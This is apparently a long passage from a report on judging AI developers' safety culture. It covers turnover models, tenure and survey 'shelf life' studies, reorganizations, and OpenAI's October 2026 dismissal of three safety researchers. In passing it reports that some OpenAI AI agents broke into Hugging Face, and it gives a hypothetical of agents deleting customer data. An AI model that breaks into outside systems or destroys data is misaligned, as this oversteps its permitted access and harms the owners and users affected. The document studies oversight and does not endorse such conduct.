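The remaining share measures how many of today's staff the assessors could have met, but a company can replace most of its people and keep its habits. The invented developer's testers had learned to ask for no more time than the schedule could spare. If they all left and their replacements met the same schedule and managers, the habit would probably return within months. A company can also lose a habit in a week while keeping almost all its staff, for instance by dismissing one person for something that colleagues do every day. Staff turnover is therefore a reason to reassess a culture, and an assessor who does so needs to know how a culture passes from one group of employees to the next.

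### Hiring, learning and leaving

An organization's culture persists or changes through who joins, what they learn and who leaves. People tend to apply to organizations that suit them, and recruiters tend to choose applicants who seem to fit. Newcomers then learn the norms, partly from formal training but largely from everyday contact with colleagues, who show them which rules matter. People who don't fit are more likely to leave. *The influence of organizational tenure on safety climate strength* (Beus, Bergman and Payne, 2010) describes how these processes should make an organization's members more alike over time.

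Growth, departures and reorganization happen at the same time, so a departure has no fixed effect on culture. A developer that loses an engineer who taught a dozen newcomers how to stop a risky test has fewer people to pass on that practice, but losing one who mocked people for stopping tests may improve the culture. The effect also depends on who replaces the engineer and who is left to train the replacement.

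### Simulations of a changing workforce

Two American organization researchers simulated the three processes on a computer in 1991. *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2021) applies a model with the same three parts to subjects including mergers, decline and top management teams. *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因* (髙橋 [Takahashi], 2021) explains how the 1991 version works and then rebuilds it.

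In the 1991 model, each employee has a score for how fully they have taken on the organization's culture, and the average score is the measure of that culture. Growth and turnover determine how many people the organization hires at each step. When it hires more selectively, newcomers' scores are higher and less varied. Training by management and the influence of coworkers then raise scores, which decay without reinforcement. Employees leave because they fit poorly or for unrelated reasons, such as a better job.

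More selective hiring and stronger training by management both raised that average. Turnover barely changed it, and it also settled at a stable level when the organization grew fast.

A simpler calculation shows how an average can stay the same while the people behind it change. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that newcomers arrive with a score h, and that each month existing staff close a fraction m of the gap between their score and 100. If newcomers make up a fraction e of each month's workforce, and the people who leave are typical of the staff, then:

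settled average = [(1 − e) × m × 100 + e × h] / [(1 − e) × m + e]

In the table, m is 10%. That figure, the newcomers' scores and the two turnover rates are illustrative. The growth rate is Anthropic's average between its two published headcounts.

| Case | Newcomers in each month's workforce | Newcomers' score | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size, 7% of staff replaced each year | 0.6% | 50 | 97 |
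| Constant size, 30% of staff replaced each year | 2.9% | 50 | 88 |
| Growth at Anthropic's average pace, nobody leaves | 7.9% | 50 | 77 |
| The same growth with less selective hiring | 7.9% | 30 | 68 |

In the second case, only 17% of the original staff remain after five years, yet the average is still 88. Fast growth gives a lower but stable average. A company that had always grown at Anthropic's pace would stay at 77 while the share of its original staff who remained fell towards zero.

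The average changes when the pace of growth changes. If a company with an average of 97 suddenly grew as fast as Anthropic, its average would fall halfway to 77 in less than four months. An assessor should therefore compare the pace of hiring before and after the evidence was collected, since two headcounts can't show whether hiring sped up. The speed at which new employees learn matters just as much, and an assessor can estimate it by asking the same questions of people who joined one, six and twelve months ago.

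髙橋 thought the 1991 model left out too much of how people influence one another. In the rebuilt version, simulated recruiters meet applicants in a labour market, and employees move around the organization and learn from the particular colleagues they bump into. Growth and turnover also make recruiters less choosy, because they have more places to fill. The simulation ran 30 times for each setting, with these results after 100 steps on a 100-point scale:

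| Setting raised | From low to medium | From medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | About 2 points lower | About 2 points lower |
| Turnover | About 3.5 points higher | About 2 points higher |
| Management's effort to spread the culture | About 2 points higher | About 7 points higher |

Turnover strengthens the culture in this version because employees who fit poorly leave and recruiters replace them with people they have already screened and influenced. The chance of leaving at each step is (1 − C)³ × A + E, where C is the employee's score from 0 to 1, A is the pressure on people who don't fit, and E is the chance of leaving for any other reason. With illustrative values of 0.5 for A and 0.01 for E, someone who scores 0.2 has a 27% chance of leaving and someone who scores 0.8 has a 1.4% chance.

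A little training by management only offsets the decay of a culture, but above a certain threshold, employees begin to pass the culture on to one another. For a fast-growing developer, this would mean that a short safety briefing for new staff might achieve very little, while a programme three times as long might achieve far more than three times as much.

The growth result is less informative because, as 髙橋 acknowledges, it follows almost directly from the assumption that growing organizations hire less selectively. The settings also aren't realistic quantities, so the direction of each effect means more than its size. Neither simulation measured a real company, and their turnover results differ because their designs differ. An assessor can use the simulations to decide what to ask, but not to predict a score.

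### Which assumptions fit an AI developer

The assumption about hiring is plausible but uncertain. A developer with many applicants for each job could grow fast and remain selective. But it may select for research skill and pay little attention to how candidates behave when a safety test delays a launch. Its interview questions and recorded reasons for rejecting candidates would show which qualities it selects for.

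In the rebuilt model, a newcomer who meets a colleague with a higher score moves towards that score, while the colleague's score stays the same. That assumption suits a nuclear plant, where most people a newcomer meets have been there for years. If half of a developer's staff arrived in the past nine months, about half of a newcomer's random encounters will be with people who are also still learning how things are done. The newcomers may agree on a habit that no long-serving employee would recognize. The models also leave out AI agents. An engineer who takes her questions to an agent has fewer of the conversations through which the simulated employees learn.

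The model's assumption about who leaves applies least well to AI developers. Anthropic's employees have had a strong financial reason to stay whether or not they fit in. Several people who left OpenAI had led safety work, including Jan Leike, who criticized the company's priorities. If C measures commitment to safety, departures like his remove people with high scores, so turnover weakens the culture instead of strengthening it as the model predicts.

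Both models have a more basic problem as measures of safety. A high score means that an employee has adopted whatever culture the organization promotes. If managers reward speed over caution, the company's score rises when a cautious tester resigns, even though its safety culture may be weaker. An assessor has to establish what the culture values before asking whether growth has diluted it.

### Tenure and agreement about safety

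Beus and colleagues tested part of this theory on real employees. In late 2007 they surveyed a large international chemical company, and about 8,790 of some 20,260 employees and contractors responded. The analysis covered 80 worksites, where average tenure was 8.6 years. Staff rated eight statements on a five-point scale, including one that site management was strict about safety even when work fell behind schedule. The researchers measured disagreement at each site by the standard deviation of staff scores.

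Staff agreed more at sites with longer average tenure. The correlation between tenure and disagreement was −0.24, so tenure accounted for about 6% of the variation in disagreement between sites. After the researchers controlled for average age, the riskiness of the work and the site's average climate score, the effect shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

They also found that an extra year of tenure went with a larger gain in agreement at sites where people had already been there a long time (the coefficient for tenure squared was −0.24). They had expected tenure to matter most at the start, because newcomers learn quickly. One of their suggested explanations is that people who don't fit can take years to leave.

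The study only weakly supports treating short tenure as a warning sign. It compared different sites at one time, so it can't show that any site's staff came to agree as they stayed longer. The average tenure in the study was more than ten times the estimated nine-month median at Anthropic, and a curve fitted to long-established chemical sites may not apply to a company where hardly anyone has been employed for three years.

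Agreement among staff doesn't mean the safety climate is good, since long-serving staff may agree that their managers ignore safety. The correlation between a site's average tenure and its average climate score was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that AI developers should report the spread of answers as well as the average. An average of 3.5 could come from a company where almost everyone is lukewarm, or from one where long-serving staff trust their managers and new staff don't.

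### What leaders and reorganizations change

Hiring, learning and departures change a culture over months, through many people. A chief executive can move a team in a day, which doesn't immediately change the team's values but does change who can object, and to whom. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives dangerous advice. Before the move, she tells a head of safety, who can take the matter to the chief executive. After it, she tells a research manager who is also responsible for the launch date. She may care exactly as much as before, but the manager has a reason to play down her objection.

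OpenAI said it merged safety with research in July 2026 to give safety staff an earlier role in launch decisions. Despite the arguments against such a merger, that earlier role could be a real benefit. A tester who joins a project while researchers are still choosing its design may get them to drop a dangerous feature, while one who first sees the finished model can only ask them to delay it.

A disagreement at OpenAI that summer shows how hard it is to tell which effect is stronger. Some of the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes friction over how much METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could see in its investigation of the break-in. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety,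 wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR.

Someone worried about the merger could point out that the executive responsible for safety was protecting research secrets. A supporter could reply that she had to weigh both concerns, that the inquiry went ahead, and that the company chose an internal critic to help with it. A separate head of safety might have reached the same compromise, since any company would want to protect its designs.

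An assessor could test the two arguments by comparing the records of a few models from before and after the merger. If OpenAI's reason is right, safety staff should have joined projects earlier after the merger and changed more designs. If the critics are right, fewer safety objections should have delayed a launch, and fewer should have reached anyone outside research. Both could be true, which would mean the merger made safety staff more useful on ordinary problems but less able to stop a product their managers badly wanted to release.

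Survey scores from before and after a merger, a round of layoffs or a change of leadership would also help, but a change in the average can have more than one cause. Suppose the 100 people in a safety department give an average of 3.9 out of 5 when asked whether anyone would act on their concerns. During a reorganization, 40 of them leave and 40 newcomers replace them. The average is then 3.5.

| What happened | The 60 who stayed, before | The 60 who stayed, after | The 40 newcomers | New average |
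|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomers are less confident | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| The reorganization lowered confidence | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the developer needs to find out what its newcomers have seen or been told, and better training might help. In the second, people who knew the old arrangement trust the new one less, and training won't fix that. To tell these cases apart, the assessor needs to link each person's answers across the surveys. Staff may not want their employer to be able to do that, so an outside body should hold the codes that link the answers.

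A change in survey results after a reorganization may have another cause, such as a serious incident or a fall in the share price between the surveys. A comparison with a department that didn't reorganize would help to rule this out. Simulations can show how a merger might affect a culture, but they can't replace a survey taken beforehand, so a developer that plans to merge two teams should survey both of them first.

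### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Three people are less than 0.1% of the roughly 4,500 the company employed in March, so their departure hardly affects the share of staff who remain, but it may have had a much larger effect on what their colleagues think they are allowed to do.

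Korbak and Balesni had both been working with outsiders. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read, since researchers rely on that reasoning to see what a model is doing. Both were in touch with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal, and METR had contracted him to help read the agents' logs.

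On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model, and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with an outside researcher, Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

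In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put their case to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory groups. They wrote that their dismissal left them "worried that the norms inside OpenAI are shifting", which is a more careful claim than saying that the norms have shifted. They also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal until the week before, and they asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

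OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. Its research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The two sides disagree on several points that an assessor with access to the company could check.

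| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on outside contact | The company was still developing policies during the Hugging Face investigation | The policies on sensitive information were clear | Dated versions of each policy and the messages that announced them |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals | Records of how managers treated other staff who used it |
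| Wang's access to an executive's email | She asked IT to remove it, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem | IT requests and mailbox logs |
| Reason for the dismissals | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled | A serious breach of trust that the letter leaves out | The investigation report |
| Effect on colleagues | Colleagues are afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders | Staff debate safety every day, often critically | Confidential interviews with staff chosen at random |

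The most useful comparison may be with people who kept their jobs. The security team also questioned other employees, according to Hindustan Times. If some of those who stayed had used Signal in the same way but were less critical of the company, the researchers' account would look stronger. OpenAI's account would look stronger if it had also dismissed people who broke the same rule but had never raised a safety concern.

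The evidence about fear is second-hand. Korbak says colleagues told him they were afraid, and he has an obvious interest in showing that his dismissal did harm. But OpenAI's assurance that debate is thriving comes from its research leaders, and frightened employees would probably not confide in them. Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing frontier AI development. The petition shows that hundreds of staff were willing to take a public position before the dismissals, but not whether they still are.

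Both sides could be right. OpenAI may have dismissed the three for breaking a rule, and the dismissals may still have frightened other employees, especially any who had unknowingly broken the same rule. For a judgement about safety culture, the effect on staff matters at least as much as the company's motive, because employees who believe that OpenAI punishes dissent will keep quiet whether or not they are right.

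The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside oversight. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI has said it is completing contracts with outside assessors and that it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. If most of the pilot took place before the dismissals, it is weak evidence of how the company treats outsiders now. The next contract will be better evidence, particularly its terms on what assessors may see and publish.

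David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and wrote an essay about his decision. He was not dismissed, which removes one reason to doubt a former employee's account. But people who resign and publicly explain why are rarely typical of those who stay. An assessor should use such an essay to find questions, then look for records that could answer them. In Robinson's case, the drafts of the safety reports are the obvious place to start, because they would show the original wording, what managers changed and whether anyone objected.

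From the public accounts alone, an assessor could conclude that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni at least partly over how they communicated with outsiders. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, repeated access to an executive's email. The researchers and OpenAI also disagree about whether the rules were clear. These accounts give an assessor good reason to doubt that a finding from the summer about how freely OpenAI's staff speak to outsiders still holds, but they can't establish that OpenAI was punishing dissent or that fear is widespread.

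Records of the concerns that staff raise could help show whether the dismissals made people afraid to speak up. Suppose, as an illustration, that OpenAI's safety staff raised 40 concerns in the two months before the dismissals and 25 in the two months after. The drop might mean that people were afraid, or that the company tested fewer models. If the number of tests stayed the same and the share of concerns raised anonymously rose from a tenth to a half, fear would be the more likely explanation.

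## How long a culture finding stays valid

An event like the dismissals at OpenAI gives an assessor an obvious reason to revisit a finding. Most findings age without such an event, and the authority has to guess when they are too old to rely on. Researchers have studied how long safety surveys keep predicting accidents, mostly at chemical and nuclear plants. In one of these studies, the limit for fairly serious incidents was about three months. An assessor can't simply apply that figure to an AI developer, partly because a finding can go out of date in more than one sense.

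### The score, the culture and the prediction

Suppose assessors visit an AI developer in January. Staff give an average of 3.9 out of 5 when asked whether anyone would act on a safety concern. Release records show that managers usually delay a launch when testers find a problem. The assessors conclude that the developer is unlikely to release a model with a serious known flaw. By September, any one of these three findings could be out of date while the other two still hold.

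The score is no longer valid if repeating the survey would give a clearly different number. That can happen even if the culture hasn't changed, for instance because the company announced job cuts in the week of the second survey. The finding's description of the culture is no longer valid if managers have stopped delaying launches. The score could still be 3.9, because staff outside the release meetings may take months to notice. The prediction is no longer valid if the January evidence doesn't help anyone judge how likely incidents are now. For example, a developer that gives its AI agents access to customers' bank accounts creates new ways for things to go wrong, even if its managers are as careful as they were in January.

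A licensing authority would care about a company's safety culture and its incidents, and about the culture score only as evidence of them. Most of the research tests how well scores predict incidents, because companies keep incident records but rarely repeat a full culture assessment.

### Survey scores and incidents at 42 chemical sites

*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) is the most direct test. In 2007 a multinational chemical manufacturer invited about 14,000 employees to take a health and safety survey, and 8,198 responded within the month. The researchers used 7,467 of the responses, from 42 sites in 12 countries for which they also had incident records and staff numbers. Eight statements measured safety climate, including one about whether supervisors insist on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable.

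The company's database held more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before the survey and the two years after it, in five grades:

- learning events, such as a leaking pipe, which sites could choose whether to report;
- near misses;
- Level 1 incidents, which needed no more than first aid or cost less than $10,000;
- Level 2 incidents, such as broken bones or damage of $10,000 to $150,000;
- Level 3 incidents, which killed or permanently disabled someone or cost more than $150,000.

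Level 3 incidents were too rare to analyse. For each of the other grades, the researchers counted incidents per employee at each site over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. After adjusting for other differences between sites, such as how hazardous the chemical process was, the region, and average staff tenure, they calculated how much more of the variation in incident rates the survey score accounted for.

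| Period after the survey | Learning events | Near misses | Level 1 (minor) | Level 2 (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 2 months | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| First 3 months | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 4 months | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| First 6 months | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First 12 months | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
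| First 24 months | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that the survey stops predicting moderate incidents after three months, and they advise companies to survey staff at least quarterly. Mindy Bergman, the lead author, went further in a press release quoted in Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*, saying that an assessment has "basically no predictive power" from four months out. That is a fair summary only of the results for moderate incidents. The same survey accounted for about 5% of the variation in minor incidents over the full two years, and it never predicted near misses. Bergman and colleagues write in the paper that a survey has no single shelf life.

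The researchers also tested the reverse, whether past incidents predicted the survey score. Learning events in the month before the survey accounted for 3.5% of the variation in scores, and those in the 13 months before it for 13.3%. Staff had worked at these sites for an average of ten and a half years, so they could judge their managers on a long record. At a developer where the median employee arrived nine months ago, most people would have to rely on recent events and what colleagues had told them, so their answers might change faster, although no one has tested this.

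### Problems with the four-month figure

The study covers thousands of people but few moderate incidents. Sites averaged 4.8 such incidents in the year after the survey, if the paper's averages are plain counts, as they appear to be. That makes about 200 incidents across the 42 sites, or 17 a month, so in a typical month at least 25 sites had none. The strongest result in the table, 10.8% for the first month, probably depends on about 20 incidents. If a few of those had happened at other sites, the figure could have been very different.

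The researchers acknowledge that they may have read too much into small fluctuations. Because they had so few sites, they did not test for statistical significance and instead treated anything above 1% as worth interpreting. A rough calculation suggests that this threshold is too low. They adjusted for other differences between sites using eight variables, which together account for about 31% of the variation in moderate incidents. After those adjustments, a random number in place of each site's survey score would account for about 2% of the variation on average (0.69 divided by the 33 remaining degrees of freedom). Only the first-month figure for moderate incidents is well above that. A survey with no predictive value would be expected to produce the 1.9% seen at four months, but a weak and lasting relationship could easily produce it too.

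The periods overlap, and each one contains all the months before it, so subtracting one regression coefficient from a later one shows what happened in between. For moderate incidents, the coefficient is −0.015 after three months, −0.004 after ten and −0.019 after seventeen. Sites with better scores therefore had fewer moderate incidents in the first three months, slightly more than their share from the fourth month to the tenth, and fewer again from the eleventh to the seventeenth, when the total effect was as large as in the first three months. If the scores had stopped predicting incidents in the fourth month, they should not have started again in the eleventh, so the result for the middle months may be mostly noise.

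Minor incidents were far more common, at about 22 per site a year, and show no such dip. Their coefficient is −0.161 after one year and −0.355 after two, so the second year contributed −0.194, slightly more than the first. This suggests that a survey can describe differences between sites for at least two years.

Some of the study's limits matter more for AI developers than for chemical companies. An authority would worry most about disasters, which belong in the one grade the researchers couldn't analyse. All the sites had the same owner and scored similarly, averaging 4.09 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Only about 2% of the variation in individual answers was between sites. Separate companies might differ more, and a survey that picks up larger differences could predict incidents better and for longer.

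The study also tested only eight survey statements, which cover much less than a full culture finding. The assumptions underlying a safety climate probably change more slowly than the climate itself, so a full finding might stay valid longer than a survey score. The researchers suggest that heavy turnover or a merger could make a survey expire, because it would no longer represent enough of the current staff. But they had no data on staff turnover, so their results can't show that this happened.

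### Evidence from a year after the survey

Studies that look a year ahead find that surveys can predict incidents to some extent, though the evidence is patchy. This suggests that surveys don't generally stop predicting incidents after three or four months.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) used the same 2007 survey, but looked at 62 of the company's sites and a different set of 12 statements about how well each site managed hazardous processes. It correlated each statement with incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. Most statements predicted very little. The exception was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site," which had a correlation of −0.42 with moderate environmental incidents, such as spills, over the following year. Agreement that sites corrected safety problems promptly had a correlation of −0.29 with the same incidents.

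The researchers calculated 48 correlations for environmental incidents in the year after the survey. Three were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. But two of the three involve the statement about housekeeping, which also predicted minor fires, and one statement wouldn't normally recur this often by chance. Housekeeping may have remained predictive because it is something staff can see and a site is slow to change. An equivalent statement for an AI developer might be that the team closes known safety bugs before it starts on new features.

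*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, also supports the time limit. It separates studies that measured injuries after the survey from those that measured them before it, which many researchers had treated as interchangeable. For groups such as teams or worksites, the average correlation was −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries, and −0.29 between injuries and later safety climate. Surveys therefore reflected past injuries at least as well as they predicted future ones. If an assessor finds that low scores go with many past accidents, that does not show that the scores can predict future ones.

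The forward correlation also got weaker as studies counted injuries over a longer period. The length of the period accounted for 39% of the differences between results, but made no difference in the other direction. That fits the idea that a culture finding stays valid for a limited time, but there were only 11 forward results, and they varied widely. Beus and colleagues expect the true correlation to range from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings. The gap between −0.24 and −0.29 is much too small to matter given that spread.

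Neal and Griffin (2006) followed workgroups for five years and measured safety climate in the second and fourth. According to Bergman and colleagues, climate in the second year was related to accidents in the fifth, but not in the third or fourth. No theory of how findings expire predicts this pattern, and it is probably a coincidence. A more useful result from the same study, reported in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), is that safe behaviour predicted accident rates in the following year, although climate did not. Climate affected people's motivation, which affected what they did. If this holds elsewhere, evidence of what staff do may keep its predictive value longer than evidence of what they think.

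Morrow and colleagues also did the study most relevant to a licensing authority, because it covers nearly a whole licensed industry. Between June and August 2010, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites, an average of 46 per site, answered a survey about safety culture. The researchers compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. All of 2011 falls outside the four-month limit, because it runs from almost five months to more than 16 months after the survey closed.

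| Measure of performance | Correlation with the survey, 2010 | Correlation with the survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Errors by staff | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Inspection findings linked to culture | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
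| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Over the year, five of the 11 correlations weakened and six strengthened. With only 63 sites, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.2, so most of these changes could be due to chance. The link with allegations may also have strengthened partly because of one extreme site, since an outlier can distort a correlation. That site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six, and no site had more than 16 in 2011.

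Still, in 2011 all 11 correlations pointed in the expected direction and seven were statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of four months. Culture at these sites may have changed slowly, so that the 2010 survey still described them. Or poorly run sites may tend to stay poorly run for many reasons, such as old equipment, and the survey simply identified the sites with problems. The correlations don't adjust for a site's performance in 2010, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't cover the second to fifth years after a survey, although regulators in Britain and Canada allow up to five years between full assessments.

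### Why a prediction can fail while the culture stays the same

Even if the survey at the chemical company had stopped predicting moderate incidents in the fourth month, this wouldn't show that the culture had changed by then. Bergman and colleagues suggest that the company may have fixed the causes of serious incidents at the sites where they happened. Sites with low scores would then have had fewer incidents than their scores implied. Minor cuts and bruises might not have prompted such fixes, which would explain why the survey continued to predict them.

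At an AI developer, safety climate scores could stop predicting incidents even if the culture stays the same. Suppose that in January one team scores 3.2 for safety climate and another scores 4.1, and that over the next two months the lower-scoring team's agents delete customer data more often. The developer then assigns two outside reviewers to that team, and its incidents fall to the level of the other's. The January scores no longer predict which team will have more incidents. But if the team's manager still regards the reviews as a nuisance, the culture has not changed, and the deletions will probably return when the reviewers leave. An assessor who saw only the incident counts might report that the culture had improved.

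Changes in reporting can have the same effect. At the chemical company, the average rate of near misses was more than four times as high in the third month after the survey as in the month before it. Sites varied so widely that a few of them must account for most of the rise. Those sites may have become more dangerous, or their managers may have started asking for reports. Underreporting is a more serious problem for an authority. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, in part because employees fear punishment, so a company with a bad culture can have few recorded incidents.

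Incidents and climate also affect each other. *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate* (Payne, 2023) notes that theories of climate include feedback, in which behaviour and its results shape later climate. A frightening accident can make people more careful, so even a survey that correctly predicted the accident can be out of date soon afterwards.

A recent study suggests that scores can stay steady while their predictive value fades. For *The day-to-day stability of safety climate*, Payne, Dumlao and colleagues asked 70 offshore oil and gas workers about safety every day for 28 days and collected 1,623 answers. According to Texas A&M, where the research took place, the workers' perceptions changed little from day to day but began to lose predictive power after about three weeks. The team recommends monthly surveys. A four-week study of 70 people can't establish how long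 a finding lasts, and offshore crews may not resemble software engineers. But the result is a reason not to assume that everything a survey implied still holds just because a repeat survey gives the same average.

A culture survey score can also keep predicting injuries after the culture has changed. Across chemical sites, the number of minor incidents in the year before the survey correlated at 0.90 with the number in the year after. Part of that reflects size, since large sites have more incidents every year, but hazards such as worn stairs and awkward machinery also persist. If a low score mostly reflected working conditions like these, it would continue to predict minor injuries even after a new manager had transformed the site's attitude to safety.

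### A simple model of an ageing finding

None of these studies measures how quickly a culture changes from good to bad or back, which is what an authority most needs to know. A simple model, whose inputs are all illustrative, shows how much a finding's validity over time depends on that speed.

Suppose that a developer's safety culture is always either adequate or inadequate, and that it switches from one to the other at an average rate of r times a month, equally often in each direction. The assessors' finding has an 85% chance of being right when they collect the evidence. After t months, the culture is in its original state with probability s = (1 + e^(−2rt)) / 2, which allows for cultures that have switched and switched back. The finding is right if it was right at first and the culture is in its original state, or if it was wrong at first and the culture has since switched. That gives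 0.85s + 0.15(1 − s), which simplifies to:

chance that the finding is still right = 0.5 + 0.35 × e^(−2rt)

| Rate r, per month | Average time between switches | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 5 years | Time until the chance falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | About 17 years | 84% | 81% | 69% | About 34 months |
| 0.02 | About 4 years | 81% | 72% | 53% | About 8.4 months |
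| 0.05 | 20 months | 76% | 61% | 50% | About 3.4 months |

If the authority needs to be at least 75% sure, a finding stays valid for about 34 months at the slowest rate and 3.4 months at the fastest. The second figure is close to the limit that Bergman and colleagues propose, but only by coincidence, since it depends on the choice of 0.05. A rate of 0.04 would have given 4.2 months. Even at the slowest rate, a finding is only 69% likely to be right after five years, so a nuclear regulator that wanted 75% confidence would need either the shorter surveys in between or a culture that changes less than once in 17 years.

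The validity period also depends on the decision. If a mistake would be serious enough for the authority to require 80% confidence instead of 75%, the period falls from 3.4 months to about 1.5 at the fastest rate, and from 34 months to about 15 at the slowest. A more accurate assessment extends the period. With a 75% requirement, starting at 95% instead of 85% extends it to 5.9 months at the fastest rate and 59 at the slowest.

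The 50% figure comes from assuming that cultures improve as often as they deteriorate. At a developer under strong commercial pressure, deterioration may be more common. Suppose that an adequate culture becomes inadequate at a rate of 0.05 a month and an inadequate one recovers at a rate of 0.01. A favourable finding then falls to 75% after about 2.6 months, which is not much sooner than under the earlier assumption. After two years, though, it has only a 33% chance of being right, which is worse than a coin toss. An unfavourable finding would stay reliable for much longer.

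The model also simplifies real cultures. One department may be excellent while another is careless, and a single label can't describe both. The rate of change is also unlikely to be constant. A developer could go a year with little change and then merge two teams, replace a manager and rewrite its release rules within a month. The dates of those events would then be a better guide to whether the finding still holds than its age.

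### What it would take to measure the rate

No published study has measured r for an AI developer. The remaining share can't replace that measurement, because a low share is compatible with any of the rates in the table.

Repeatedly assessing the same developers and counting how often the result changes would be a slow way to measure how fast culture changes, because assessors' mistakes also change the result. If each assessment is 85% accurate and the errors are independent, two assessments of an unchanged culture will disagree about 26% of the time. For assessments six months apart, the model predicts 27% disagreement at the slowest rate of culture change and 37% at the fastest. Telling those apart with reasonable confidence would take about 140 pairs of assessments. Assessing five developers twice a year would yield ten pairs a year, so this would take 14 years.

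More detailed data would shorten the wait. Graded scores on separate questions contain more information than a verdict of adequate or inadequate. Having two independent teams assess a developer in the same month would show how much of the disagreement between assessments comes from error. The questions and the standard for "adequate" would have to stay the same, or a change in the test would look like a change in the culture. Researchers would also need the dates of reorganizations, departures and new models to see whether the rate of change rises around them.

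Some of the data may already exist in developers' archives, which should show what testers asked for in each past release, what managers decided and how long the decision took. Reviewers who didn't know the dates could rate how much weight safety received in each case. Arranging the ratings by date would then show how often the pattern changed and how long each pattern lasted. A developer that had made 30 releases in three years could supply 30 data points within weeks. The method would miss objections that nobody wrote down, and the archive would understate disagreement if staff had moved their franker conversations to disappearing messages.

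## Choosing methods that report quickly enough

If an assessment is slow, most of a finding's validity period can pass before anyone reads the report. At the fastest illustrative rate of culture change, an authority that needed 75% confidence could rely on a finding for 3.4 months. If the assessors took three months to deliver it, the authority would have about 12 days left to use it.

Assessors can choose between a full assessment, short repeated surveys, the developer's own records, and embedded assessors. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its systems or staff. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

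| Method | Likely reporting delay | Depth | Effect of staff changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Three months or more | Can reach the assumptions that people take for granted | Some interviewees may leave before the report arrives |
| Short repeated survey | Days to weeks | Safety climate only | The average can move, or stay still, because different people answered |
| Company records | Days to weeks, once the assessor has access | Decisions, but not always the reasons for them | Records outlast their authors, but new staff may keep them differently |
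| Embedded assessors | Days for a private warning, months for a public report | Depends on whom they can talk to and what they can read | Assessors can watch the changes happen |

### Full assessments

A full assessment goes deepest because it combines documents, a survey, interviews and observation, but this also makes it slow. Anthropic ran a similar, smaller study in August 2025. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes how the company surveyed 132 of its engineers, held 53 detailed interviews and studied records of how staff used its coding tool. It published the results about three months later, in early December. The study was about how AI changes work, not about safety, and managers may have seen the results sooner. But if Anthropic was growing at its average pace, about a fifth of its staff at publication had joined since the end of August.

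Reviewing documents without interviewing anyone can take almost as long. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report came out.

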